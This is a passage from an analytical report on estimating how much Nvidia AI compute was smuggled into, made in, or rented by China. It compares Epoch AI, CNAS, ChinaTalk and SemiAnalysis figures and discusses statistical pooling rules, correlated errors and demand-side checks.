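The Malaysian gap could put an upper limit on the detection rate. Suppose it represents 150,000 H100e of smuggled chips, none of them from known cases. Adding the 151,000 H100e in known cases would bring the total to at least 301,000, so the detection rate could be no higher than about 50%, which would rule out the upper part of Epoch AI's range.

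But the chips may well belong to known cases. Megaspeed has data centres in Malaysia, and the Supermicro servers allegedly went through a company in Southeast Asia. If these two schemes accounted for the whole gap, it would make the allegations more credible but wouldn't reveal any new smuggling. Monthly trade figures might help to distinguish the known cases from new smuggling. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of Supermicro servers reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. If those servers went through Malaysia and importers declared them correctly, China's recorded imports should jump at about that time.

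## Combining estimates that conflict

Epoch AI's diversion estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Its resale estimate is 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Both are supposed to measure the same total, because Epoch AI treats every smuggled chip as both diverted and resold, even when a Chinese company buys the chips through its own shell company.

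To get a single answer, Epoch AI had to pool the two distributions into one. There are several rules for pooling, and each rests on a different assumption about how the estimates could be wrong.

### Three pooling rules

The simplest rule is a mixture, which assumes that one of the estimates is right and we don't know which. If p₁ and p₂ are the two distributions and w is the probability that the first is right, the pooled distribution is

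p(x) = w × p₁(x) + (1 − w) × p₂(x)

To simulate an equal mixture of the diversion and resale estimates, each run picks one of the two at random, with equal probability, and draws a value from it. CNAS also picked among smuggling pathways at random in its model, according to the probabilities it assigned them. For Epoch AI's two estimates, an equal mixture has a median of about 605,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 195,000 to 1.9 million. This interval is about as wide as that of either estimate alone, because the two are similar and knowing that one of them is right adds little information.

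The second rule multiplies the distributions. It assumes that both estimates are independent evidence about the same number, like two measurements of a table with different tape measures. If both are log-normal, with medians m₁ and m₂ and log standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the product is log-normal too:

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

ln m = σ² × (ln m₁/σ₁² + ln m₂/σ₂²)

Each estimate is weighted by its precision, 1/σ². σ is 0.66 for diversion and 0.70 for resale, which gives precisions of 2.27 and 2.04. They add up to 4.31, so the pooled σ is 1/√4.31, or 0.48. The median is again about 605,000, but the interval is narrower, from 275,000 to 1.3 million.

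Multiplying the distributions can give a badly wrong result when estimates truly conflict. Suppose one estimate is 100,000 (50,000 to 200,000) and another is 1 million (500,000 to 2 million). Their product has a median of 316,000 and an interval of about 194,000 to 516,000. Nearly all of that interval lies between the two original ranges, where both estimates have little probability. A mixture would keep both original ranges plausible.

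Epoch AI used a third rule, which averages random draws. In each run, the computer draws one value from each estimate and takes a weighted average:

X = w × X₁ + (1 − w) × X₂

Epoch AI gave more weight to the diversion estimate because it uses more individual cases with specific quantities, some of them from indictments. Epoch AI doesn't state the weights, but a 60/40 split comes close to the published result if we treat both estimates as log-normal.

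| Pooling rule | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Interval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, equal weights | 605,000 | 195,000 to 1.9 million | 9.9 |
| Product | 605,000 | 275,000 to 1.3 million | 4.9 |
| Averaged draws, equal weights | 680,000 | 300,000 to 1.6 million | 5.3 |
| Averaged draws, 60% on diversion | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.5 million | 5.2 |
| Epoch AI's published result | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 5.5 |

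The medians differ by only about 12%, but the mixture's interval ratio is twice the product's.

The choice of rule also affects the probability of low totals. The total has about a 15% chance of being below 300,000 H100e under the equal mixture, roughly three times the chance in Epoch AI's published distribution.

### Why averaging draws narrows the range and raises the median

Averaging two independent estimates narrows the range because a low draw from one is usually paired with a middling or high draw from the other, and the two partly cancel out. The average is very low only if both draws are low, and very high only if at least one is extremely high.

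The median rises because log-normal distributions have long upper tails. Suppose the central value is 600,000, and in one run the diversion draw is half that and the resale draw is double. These errors are equal and opposite on a log scale, but the ordinary average of 300,000 and 1.2 million is 750,000, well above the central value. Epoch AI acknowledges both effects in its report.

Because of this shift, Epoch AI's combined median of 660,000 H100e is much closer to the resale median of 700,000 than to the diversion median of 530,000, even though Epoch AI gave diversion more weight. Averaging the logarithms of the draws with a 60/40 split would have given a median of about 590,000. The 70,000 difference comes from the averaging method rather than from any evidence of smuggling. It is small compared with the width of the interval, but it matters because readers usually remember the median.

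There is still a good case for Epoch AI's choice. The diversion estimate depends mostly on the detection rate and the resale estimate mostly on sales per dealer, and neither uses the other's main input. If their errors are largely unrelated, an average should be more accurate than either estimate, and ignoring that gain would make the result needlessly vague. Averaging draws also works for distributions of any shape, and the mean of the result is the weighted average of the two means, which is convenient for calculating expected costs.

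The objection to averaging draws is that it estimates a slightly different quantity. Suppose a run draws 200,000 from the diversion estimate and 2 million from the resale estimate. Only one total is true, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. A mixture would keep one of them, and the product would treat such a mismatch as very unlikely. Averaging with 60/40 weights instead records a total of 920,000, as if smugglers had brought in two separate quantities and we wanted their average.

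This matters less when the estimates are similar, as they are here. The bigger problem is that averaging, like the product, justifies a narrower range only if the estimates' errors are independent. Epoch AI says the evidence from China's grey market "helps tighten" its intervals, which is true only to the extent that errors in the resale estimate are unrelated to errors in the diversion estimate.

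### What correlation does to the result

We can relax the assumption of independence by correlating the logarithms of the two draws. A correlation of 0 keeps the draws independent, and a correlation of 1 always puts both at the same percentile of their distributions. The table uses 60/40 weights.

| Log correlation | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Interval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.5 million | 5.2 |
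| 0.5 | 630,000 | 240,000 to 1.7 million | 7.1 |
| 1 | 600,000 | 195,000 to 1.8 million | 9.4 |

A correlation of 0.5 removes about half of the narrowing, measured by σ. It also lowers the median, because the draws differ less within each run. The product is just as sensitive to correlation. Adjusting its formula for a correlation of 0.5 gives 600,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 1.6 million.

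The errors in the two estimates are probably somewhat correlated. Five cases appear in both of Epoch AI's lists of evidence. Both estimates rely on investigative journalists, so both could be too low if journalists have missed a large part of the trade. Reports suggesting that many smuggled chips were B200s affect both conversions to H100e. The same team also chose both ranges, so a tendency to assume too much or too little hidden smuggling would affect both.

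Nobody has measured the correlation between the two estimates' errors. The medians are within a factor of 1.3 of each other, but that doesn't show whether the errors are correlated, because independent errors as large as the intervals suggest would still produce medians this close about 23% of the time. Given how much evidence the estimates share, a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seems more plausible than zero. A correlation of 0.5 would put the lower end of the combined interval near 240,000 rather than 290,000.

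### CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI side by side

The same questions arise when we compare Epoch AI's result with the CNAS estimate for 2024 and ChinaTalk's for 2025. The medians and 90% intervals below are in Epoch AI's common units.

| Quantity | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
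| Chips, both years | CNAS plus ChinaTalk: 378,000 (191,000 to 1.01 million) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.09 million) |
| H100e, 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
| H100e, cumulative | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

In each year, Epoch AI's median is 24% to 30% higher than CNAS's in chips but 54% higher in H100 equivalents (H100e). The gap is wider in H100e because the two estimates assume different mixes of chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes a smaller share of the much weaker A100s than it finds in the CNAS model, so the same number of chips provides more computing power.

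For 2025, the two groups disagree about what share of the smuggled chips were B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that roughly half were B200s or B300s. ChinaTalk's medians work out to 1.44 H100e per chip, which would imply a share of around 30% if the rest were H100s. Epoch AI has the better evidence here. The Financial Times described the B200 as widely available in China, the Supermicro indictment alleges shipments of B200s from April 2025, and Megaspeed's missing chips seem to be mostly Blackwells. Using the same chip mix for both estimates would remove roughly half of the gap in H100e for 2024 and 40% for 2025.

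ChinaTalk's cumulative figure also differs because of how ChinaTalk combined the years. It added the medians, 140,000 and 312,000, to get 452,000. It seems to have added the ends of the intervals too, since the ends it reports, 193,500 and 1,345,000, equal 17,500 + 176,000 and 780,000 + 565,000.

Adding the ends of the two yearly intervals makes sense only if the errors in the two years are perfectly correlated. If the errors are independent, the combined interval is narrower (about 255,000 to 1.3 million) and the median is higher (about 490,000), because the sum of two skewed distributions has a higher median than the sum of their medians. Epoch AI's total for CNAS and ChinaTalk in chips shows the same effect, with a median of 378,000 compared with 352,000 for the sum of the yearly medians. The two years surely share some errors, so the right interval for ChinaTalk's total is probably between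 the published one and the one that assumes independence.

### How independent are the three estimates?

Three groups' estimates agree to within a factor of about 1.5, but this agreement isn't reassuring because the groups didn't work separately from different evidence.

ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure for 2024, so their agreement about that year adds no evidence. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a simulation similar to the CNAS one and converted chips to H100e using Epoch AI's method. Epoch AI's resale estimate shares its main ranges with CNAS. Its diversion estimate doesn't use the CNAS model, but it relies on many of the same newspaper investigations, and on the same Supermicro indictment as ChinaTalk's estimate.

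The researchers also know one another's work. Epoch AI thanks Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who wrote the CNAS paper, and ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria for feedback on its report. Such feedback usually catches mistakes, so it probably improved the report. But it also makes agreement between the estimates less informative, because a reviewer who finds a number surprisingly high or low is likely to say so.

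We can express this dependence as an effective number of estimates. If n equally good estimates all have the same correlation ρ with one another, averaging them reduces the variance only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent estimates would. Three estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent ones, and three with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.15.

ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates draw on the same dealers, news reports and indictment, so treating them as independent would count that evidence twice and give false precision. Multiplying their cumulative distributions as if they were independent produces a median of about 560,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 300,000 to 1.1 million. The upper bound of that interval is about 3.6 times the lower bound, compared with 5.5 times for Epoch AI and 7.0 times for ChinaTalk.

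A better approach is to pool the evidence before modeling. An estimator could take the best available range for each input, such as the number of dealers, their sales, the chip mix and the detection rate, and use each piece of evidence once. Where researchers disagree about an input, the model can use a mixture for that input alone. Epoch AI's estimate is already close to this because it includes most of the evidence that CNAS and ChinaTalk used. A reader who wants one number should probably start from Epoch AI's result and widen its interval a little instead of averaging all three estimates.

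The problem also arises when databases incorporate earlier estimates. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI added smuggled Nvidia chips to its chip-ownership database on 30 April 2026, one day after publishing its smuggling report. A later estimate of China's compute that draws on the database may therefore include the 660,000 figure without mentioning smuggling. If it does, any agreement between its total and Epoch AI's is partly circular, because both rely on the same figure.

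Epoch AI's trade analysis is more independent, because errors in Malaysian and Chinese customs records have little to do with what dealers tell reporters. But the gap of about $3 billion that Epoch AI found would represent at most a couple of hundred thousand H100e, and it covers only one route. It could make very low totals less likely, but it wouldn't narrow the range further because it doesn't favour any of the remaining plausible values over the others.

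### When another estimate is far higher

A newer estimate conflicts with all three. In November 2026, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, excluding chips such as the H20 that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to between 1.5 million chips (if all were B200s drawing 1,000 watts each) and 2.14 million (if all were H200s drawing 700 watts each).

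The 2.14 million H200s would be about 2.1 million H100e and the 1.5 million B200s about 3.75 million, so the smaller chip count represents more compute. Both totals are above the upper end of Epoch AI's interval.

Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025. If smuggling continued at the 2025 rate for another ten months, the estimate's median would rise from 660,000 to about 1.06 million. Another part may come from converting gigawatts to H100e. Tom's Hardware assumes that the 1.5 gigawatts is the rated power of the chips alone, but SemiAnalysis doesn't say how it calculated the figure. If the figure also included the rest of the servers and the cooling, and the chips used only half the power, the range would fall to 1.1–1.9 million H100e, which fits Epoch AI's updated estimate fairly well.

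SemiAnalysis says the Commerce Department reached a similar conclusion about the scale, which would be important if the department had confirmed it or if we knew what evidence it used. SemiAnalysis also tracks chip production and destinations, so its errors are probably less correlated with Epoch AI's than CNAS's or ChinaTalk's are. But it gives no interval and no breakdown by chip, so we can't calculate the estimate's precision or apply the product rule.

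We can still combine the estimates as a mixture. Suppose there is a one-third chance that SemiAnalysis and Tom's Hardware's conversion are both right, and otherwise we use Epoch AI's estimate, updated to October 2026 with the same σ. The mixture gives about a 40% chance that the total exceeds 2 million H100e, compared with about 11% from Epoch AI's distribution alone. The one-third is only a guess, but the difference shows how much the result depends on whether we trust the higher estimate. Finding out what the 1.5 gigawatts includes would help more than any choice of pooling rule.

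### Weighting estimators by their track record

So far the weights have been judgements. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke and his colleagues proposed a way to measure them, now known as the classical model. Experts answer the question of interest, such as how many chips smugglers brought into China, along with test questions from the same field. The organisers know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, the experts typically give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile.

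The organisers then calculate two scores. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least as badly as this one by chance. On ten questions, a calibrated expert has about a 7% chance of having three or more answers fall outside the 90% intervals, but only about a 0.2% chance of having five or more do so. (The full score also checks how the answers fall on either side of the medians.) Information measures how narrow the expert's distributions are, so that nobody can do well just by giving enormous ranges. An expert's weight is

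weight = statistical accuracy × information

if statistical accuracy exceeds a cut-off, and zero otherwise. The organisers scale the weights to add up to 1 and use them in a mixture. Because accuracy can vary by a factor of thousands between experts while information varies much less, overconfident experts usually end up with almost no weight.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested the method on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when scored on the same questions used to set the weights. Because that is an easy test, they also set the weights using 80% of the questions and scored the result on the remaining 20%. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally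 good, the probability of a result at least that strong would be about 0.1%.

Most of the gain from performance weights came from narrower distributions. On the questions held back for testing, performance weights gave about twice as much information as equal weights but only about three-quarters of the statistical accuracy. Their combined score was still higher, but someone who mainly wants to avoid missing the true value might prefer equal weights.

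Other researchers have found weaker evidence for performance weights. Robert Clemen examined 14 earlier studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40. All three researchers removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question.

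Colson and Cooke argue that this procedure is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, so the pooled probability of tails is 50%. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the second's weight, and the pooled probability of tails falls to 32%. The test then penalises the method for giving the removed tail too low a probability. Removing a head causes the same problem in reverse.

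The example is convincing, though Cooke is defending his own method. The size of the advantage also depends on how one measures it. When Colson and Cooke averaged over all sizes of training set instead of using only the 80% split, performance weights did better in 23 of the 33 studies. The advantage seems real, but it is not reliable enough to assume in any particular study.

A common, simpler shortcut is to average the experts' percentiles, separately taking the mean of their 5th percentiles, their medians and their 95th percentiles. In the same data, the resulting distributions failed a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level in 18 of the 33 studies, while equal-weight mixtures failed in only one. Averaging percentiles ignores disagreement between experts, so if two experts give narrow ranges far apart, the result is a narrow range in the middle.

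Epoch AI's method averages independent draws, which gives a narrower range than averaging percentiles, because averaging percentiles is the same as averaging perfectly correlated draws. The failures in these studies are a good reason not to extend the method to estimates that disagree, such as those of Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis. They don't show that Epoch AI's own interval is too narrow, because its two inputs overlap heavily and averaging their percentiles would give almost the same range as a mixture.

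The classical model would be hard to apply to chip smuggling because each group has published only a few intervals and nobody knows any of the true values. The closest thing to a track record comes from the CNAS paper, which in October 2023 gave a 50% chance that smugglers would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if they made a concerted effort. The same researchers later estimated 140,000 for that year. The forecast looks far too low, but this comparison only tests one of their estimates against another.

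Researchers could test experts with questions about related quantities that will become public, such as how many chips Nvidia sells in a quarter or how many servers a court finds that a defendant diverted. An expert on Nvidia's accounts might answer the sales question very well but know little about smuggling, so as many of the questions as possible would need to be about illicit trade. Few facts about illicit trade become public in any one year.

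Even good test questions wouldn't make the estimators independent. If Epoch AI and CNAS both scored well, the classical model would give both a high weight, even though part of Epoch AI's estimate is a version of the CNAS model. With so few estimators and no scores, equal weights are a reasonable default for methods that differ substantially, but a method based mostly on another should get less weight.

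## Adding up a national total and checking it from the demand side

A national total adds up estimates of the chips that a country imports legally, smuggles in, makes itself and rents abroad, whereas pooling combines estimates of the same chips. Adding the medians is easy, but the width of the total's range depends on whether the component estimates are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

### ChinaTalk's supply-side sum

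The most detailed public sum for China is ChinaTalk's, from April 2026.

| Component | Median (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The article doesn't explain how it got the total's range, but the four lower ends add up to 1.75 million and the four upper ends to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk evidently added the lower and upper ends separately, as it had done with its two yearly ranges for smuggling.

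As with those yearly ranges, this is correct only if all the errors move together. If they are independent, we should add the standard deviations (SD) in quadrature instead:

SD(total) = √(SD₁² + SD₂² + SD₃² + SD₄²)

Treating each component as log-normal gives standard deviations of about 50,000 H100e for legal imports, 350,000 for smuggled chips, 190,000 for domestic chips and 370,000 for rented ones. If the errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of about 550,000, compared with 960,000 if they are perfectly correlated. Its 90% interval is roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million, so the ratio of its upper to lower bound falls from 2.7 to 1.8. The median again rises slightly, to just under 3 million.

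Independence is the easier of the two assumptions to defend. Estimates of legal imports come mostly from company accounts, and an error in them has little to do with how many smugglers journalists have missed. Some errors offset each other. If the chips missing from Megaspeed turn out to be in a Malaysian data centre that serves Chinese customers, the smuggled total falls and the rented total rises. A company that can rent B200s in Malaysia also has less reason to smuggle them.

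But the errors are surely correlated to some degree. The smuggling and rental estimates both rely on investigative journalism, and in both cases the same author had to guess how much the journalists had missed. With a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of components, the interval would be about 2.0 to 4.3 million, which seems a reasonable compromise.

ChinaTalk calls the other three ranges 90% intervals but doesn't give a probability for the rental range. If the rental range has less than a 90% chance of containing the true value, every version of the total's interval is too narrow, because rentals account for almost half of the total's variance if the four estimates are independent.

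### How many chips Huawei makes

Domestic chips account for only about 12% of the variance, but published estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of four. Roughly 600,000 Huawei Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the more powerful 910Cs make up about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's domestic figure.

The lowest estimate came from the US government. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Three months later, SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put the figure at 805,000 and called 200,000 "significantly off the mark".

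The two figures may describe different things. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes Kessler as saying that "production capacity" would be "at or below 200,000". If he meant what Chinese factories could make without foreign parts, his estimate could have been roughly right for that and still far too low for finished chips.

Huawei had large stocks of foreign parts. According to Patel and colleagues, it had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of export controls. A 910C uses two dies and a 910B uses one, so all the Ascends the article counts for 2024 and 2025 would have needed about 2 million dies. Even with some waste, the stockpile could have covered nearly all of them. China had also bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast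 memory that sits beside the dies, mostly from Samsung before new controls took effect in December 2024. Those stacks were enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, uses 400,000 chips as its central case for 2025 and 800,000 as its aggressive case. McGuire called the latter double the highest public estimates, although SemiAnalysis had published a figure of 805,000 in September. He instead credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. He seems to have confused two years, because SemiAnalysis gave 250,000 to 300,000 as the number of 910Cs that Chinese-made memory could support in 2026.

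Later evidence supports the higher figure. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* relays IDC data, seen by Reuters, showing that Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 and cites a teardown of a 910C that found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, which fits the stockpile explanation.

| Source | Huawei AI chips, 2025 |
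|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 or fewer |
| McGuire, central case | 400,000 |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 |
| IDC | About 812,000 |

The bottom three rows are probably not three independent confirmations. Epoch AI takes several inputs to its Huawei model from SemiAnalysis. IDC's count also seems to be broader than ChinaTalk's. IDC counts 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China in 2025 alone, while ChinaTalk counts only about 1.5 million H20s over the whole period Nvidia sold them. IDC presumably includes weaker cards, smuggled ones or both, so some of its Huawei cards may be weaker models too. Even so, its count of 812,000 Huawei cards is hard to reconcile with only 200,000 Ascends.

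The dispute over Huawei's output is large, but it has a smaller effect on the national total. If Huawei had made only 200,000 chips in 2025, all of them 910Cs, ChinaTalk's domestic figure would fall to about 530,000 H100e, just below the bottom of its range, and the national total would fall by 13%, to about 2.5 million. On paper a 910C is worth 0.77 of an H100, but McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it achieves about 60% of an H100's performance. Using 60% would lower ChinaTalk's total by roughly another 110,000 H100e.

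What counts as Chinese production matters even more for 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips that year, equal to 880,000 H100e. Only about 240,000 of those chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, a figure close to SemiAnalysis's forecast. Another 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity, and the rest use stockpiled or smuggled memory. A measure of China's self-sufficiency might reasonably count only the 240,000, but an estimate of national compute should count all 1.5 million.

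### How much compute Chinese companies rent

ChinaTalk calls its estimate of rented compute "the mother of all uncertainties". Its simulation starts from known or suspected overseas clusters, including the ByteDance and Oracle site in Johor, and applies a multiplier to account for unreported rentals.

Even a large deal can be a small share of the total. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At 2.5 H100e each, those chips equal 37,500 H100e, so it would take about 27 such deals to reach ChinaTalk's median of 1.03 million.

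King (2026) gives a much wider range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* For the upper figure, King starts with the 20 million H100e that chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Subtracting chips sold to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves 16 million. Subtracting the capacity set aside for leading American AI developers leaves about 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller buyers reduces this to about 9 million that customers anywhere could rent. For the lower figure, King adds up the rentals by Chinese customers that journalists and companies have reported.

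The figures 670,000 and 9 million are bounds, not the ends of a 90% interval, which would leave a 5% chance of a value above 9 million. On King's accounting, Chinese companies would have to rent more chips than are available worldwide to exceed 9 million. The true value could be below 670,000 only if some of the reports are wrong, perhaps because they describe machines that aren't running yet. King thinks the actual figure is probably near 670,000, "if reports are accurate".

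Treating the bounds as a log-normal 90% interval would put the median at √(0.67 × 9), or about 2.5 million H100e. That is almost four times what King considers likely, and it would raise ChinaTalk's national total from 2.8 million to 4.3 million. The mistake is easy to make because bounds and intervals are both written as a pair of numbers.

To turn the bounds into an interval, an estimator has to judge what share of the rentable compute goes to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's median implies a share of 11% of King's 9 million, and its range implies 7% to 20%. These shares seem plausible, but no cloud company has confirmed them. King's lower bound is above the bottom of ChinaTalk's range, so if the reported rentals are real and running, ChinaTalk's range should start a little higher.

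A total meant to show what Chinese developers can train should include the chips they rent abroad. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers probably can't use rented chips for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. This is doubtful because, during training, the chips exchange data mostly with one another inside the data centre, so the distance to China matters little.

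The total needs a date because the licensing rules of November 2026 could shrink the rental component faster than any other. Carnegie describes many of the rentals as five-to-seven-year contracts that were legal when it wrote in May 2026.

### Estimating demand

The day after its supply-side estimate, ChinaTalk published a second one by Nick Corvino. Corvino estimated how much compute China's AI services need, rather than counting chips.

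| Step | Calculation | Result (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips running models for users at any moment | Sum of all workloads | 237,000 |
| Chips installed for that purpose | 237,000 / 55% | 431,000 |
| Chips for training | 298 million chip-hours a year / 2,336 hours | 128,000 |
| Capacity needed | 431,000 + 128,000 | 558,000 |
| Total stock | 558,000 / 20% | 2.8 million |

Business use is the largest workload among the 237,000 H100e, at 50,000. Corvino started from OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. Treating these minimums as each organisation's actual use gives 290 trillion tokens a year, which requires about 41,000 H100e at 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour. He then added other American providers, partly based on what he calls a "vibe" of how successful they are, and assumed that Chinese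 businesses use 40% as much as American ones.

There is almost no public evidence for some of the largest workloads. Corvino assigns 45,000 H100e to surveillance, military and industrial systems and 30,000 to recommendation algorithms such as those of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. By contrast, about 300 million casual users of chatbots and similar features need only about 1,000 H100e.

The 55% allows for quiet hours and spare capacity at data centres that serve users. For training, Corvino started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised that figure by half because he suspects under-reporting. He then estimated how many training runs other developers carry out. The 2,336 hours come from assuming that training clusters work four months a year at 80% utilisation.

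The total depends most on the last step, where Corvino assumes that only 20% of the fleet is working at any moment because many chips are in transit, in newly built clusters, idle between training runs or in reserve. With 10% instead, the total is 5.6 million, and with 30% it is 1.9 million. He bases the 20% on conversations with other people and the range they commonly suggest. A November 2025 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology gives some support for a low figure. It found that the load on AI data centres varies widely and singled out those led by local governments as needing improvement, but this isn't enough to determine whether the national average is 10%, 20% or 40%.

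Corvino also counts many idle chips twice when he divides the 558,000 by 20%. He defines the percentage as the share of all chips doing anything at a given moment, so dividing by it adds idle chips to the total. But the 558,000 already includes many of them. About 194,000 of the chips installed for serving users are idle at any moment, and the training chips are idle for eight months of the year.

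On average, about 237,000 chips are serving users and 43,000 are training, or 280,000 altogether. If 20% of the fleet is working at any moment, the whole fleet is 1.4 million H100e, half of the published total. Corvino's range of 10% to 30% gives a fleet of 0.9 to 2.8 million, so his workloads match the published 2.8 million only if the share is 10%, the bottom of his range.

### How much the agreement proves

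ChinaTalk's two estimates both came to about 2.8 million, and ChinaTalk says they were compared only after both were finished. It suggests that, given the match, the estimates "may be on the right track". The two methods use very different evidence, so they are more independent of each other than the smuggling estimates from CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI are.

Even so, the two estimates are much closer than their published ranges would lead us to expect. If their errors were independent and as large as those ranges suggest, the estimates would fall within 5% of each other only about 9% of the time. Their agreement is mostly luck and doesn't show that either one is accurate to within 5%.

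The comparison was also a weak test, because the demand estimate's range of 1.9 to 5.6 million covers nearly all of the supply-side interval. If the supply-side sum had come to 4 million, a fleet utilisation of 14% would have explained it just as well. Once we stop counting idle chips twice, the central estimates are 1.4 and 2.8 million, which no longer match.

The demand estimate is more useful for checking low totals. If Corvino's workloads are about right, China needs at least half a million H100e, so a total of 300,000 would be very hard to believe. But the supply-side figures for legal imports and Huawei already rule out a total that low.

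### Checking the demand estimate with tokens

A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed out an official figure that seems to contradict the demand estimate. In March 2026 Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration, told a press conference that the country was using more than 140 trillion tokens a day, as 陈 (2026), in *我国日均词元调用量超过140万亿*, reported for the state broadcaster. At Corvino's 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour, this would take

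140 trillion / (24 × 0.8 million) ≈ 7.3 million H100e

running without a break. That is 31 times the 237,000 in his estimate and more than twice China's entire stock by either ChinaTalk method. At least one of the inputs must be badly wrong for this purpose.

The throughput figure is the most likely source of the discrepancy. Corvino used 0.8 million for business customers of large American models. The official count probably includes many tokens that take much less computation, such as those that small models produce or that users submit in documents. A chip can process a long document far faster than it can generate one, because it handles many input tokens at once.

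DeepSeek reported that over 24 hours in February 2025, about 1,800 of its H800s handled 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens, or nearly 18 million tokens per chip per hour. The system could reuse earlier computation for more than half of the input. At that rate, 140 trillion tokens a day would need only about 330,000 chips, not far from Corvino's 237,000. Most Chinese providers are presumably less efficient than DeepSeek, so the true requirement is probably higher.

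The growth in token use also shows why a fixed conversion can't work. According to the Fujian provincial government (2026), daily use rose from just over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion by the end. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* gives the official figure for July 2026 as "several hundred trillion". China's stock of chips grew far less than a hundredfold during 2025, so either each chip was handling far more tokens, or officials were counting more kinds of use, or chips had moved to this work from other uses. The reader's calculation is therefore a good objection to using 0.8 million tokens per hour for the whole country, but not good evidence that China has 7.3 million H100e.

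### China's official capacity figures

The Chinese government also publishes totals for what it calls intelligent computing capacity, in exaflops (billions of billions of calculations per second). These totals are a better test than tokens, because converting them to a number of chips requires only the H100's peak speed.

CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) attributes the figure of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025 to the National Data Administration's annual report. CCPIT doesn't give the numerical precision, but figures for nearby dates suggest it is 16-bit. CGTN (2026) and China News Service (2026) both give a 16-bit total of 1,882 exaflops for March 2026. Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025) gives 788 exaflops at 16-bit for June 2025, and Xinhua gives 2,185 for June 2026, also at 16-bit, with growth of 177%. That growth rate matches the two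 figures, so they belong to the same series. WAM's *China's digital industry revenue rises 14.8%* (2026) gives 2,592 exaflops for September 2026, up 146%, which implies about 1,054 a year earlier.

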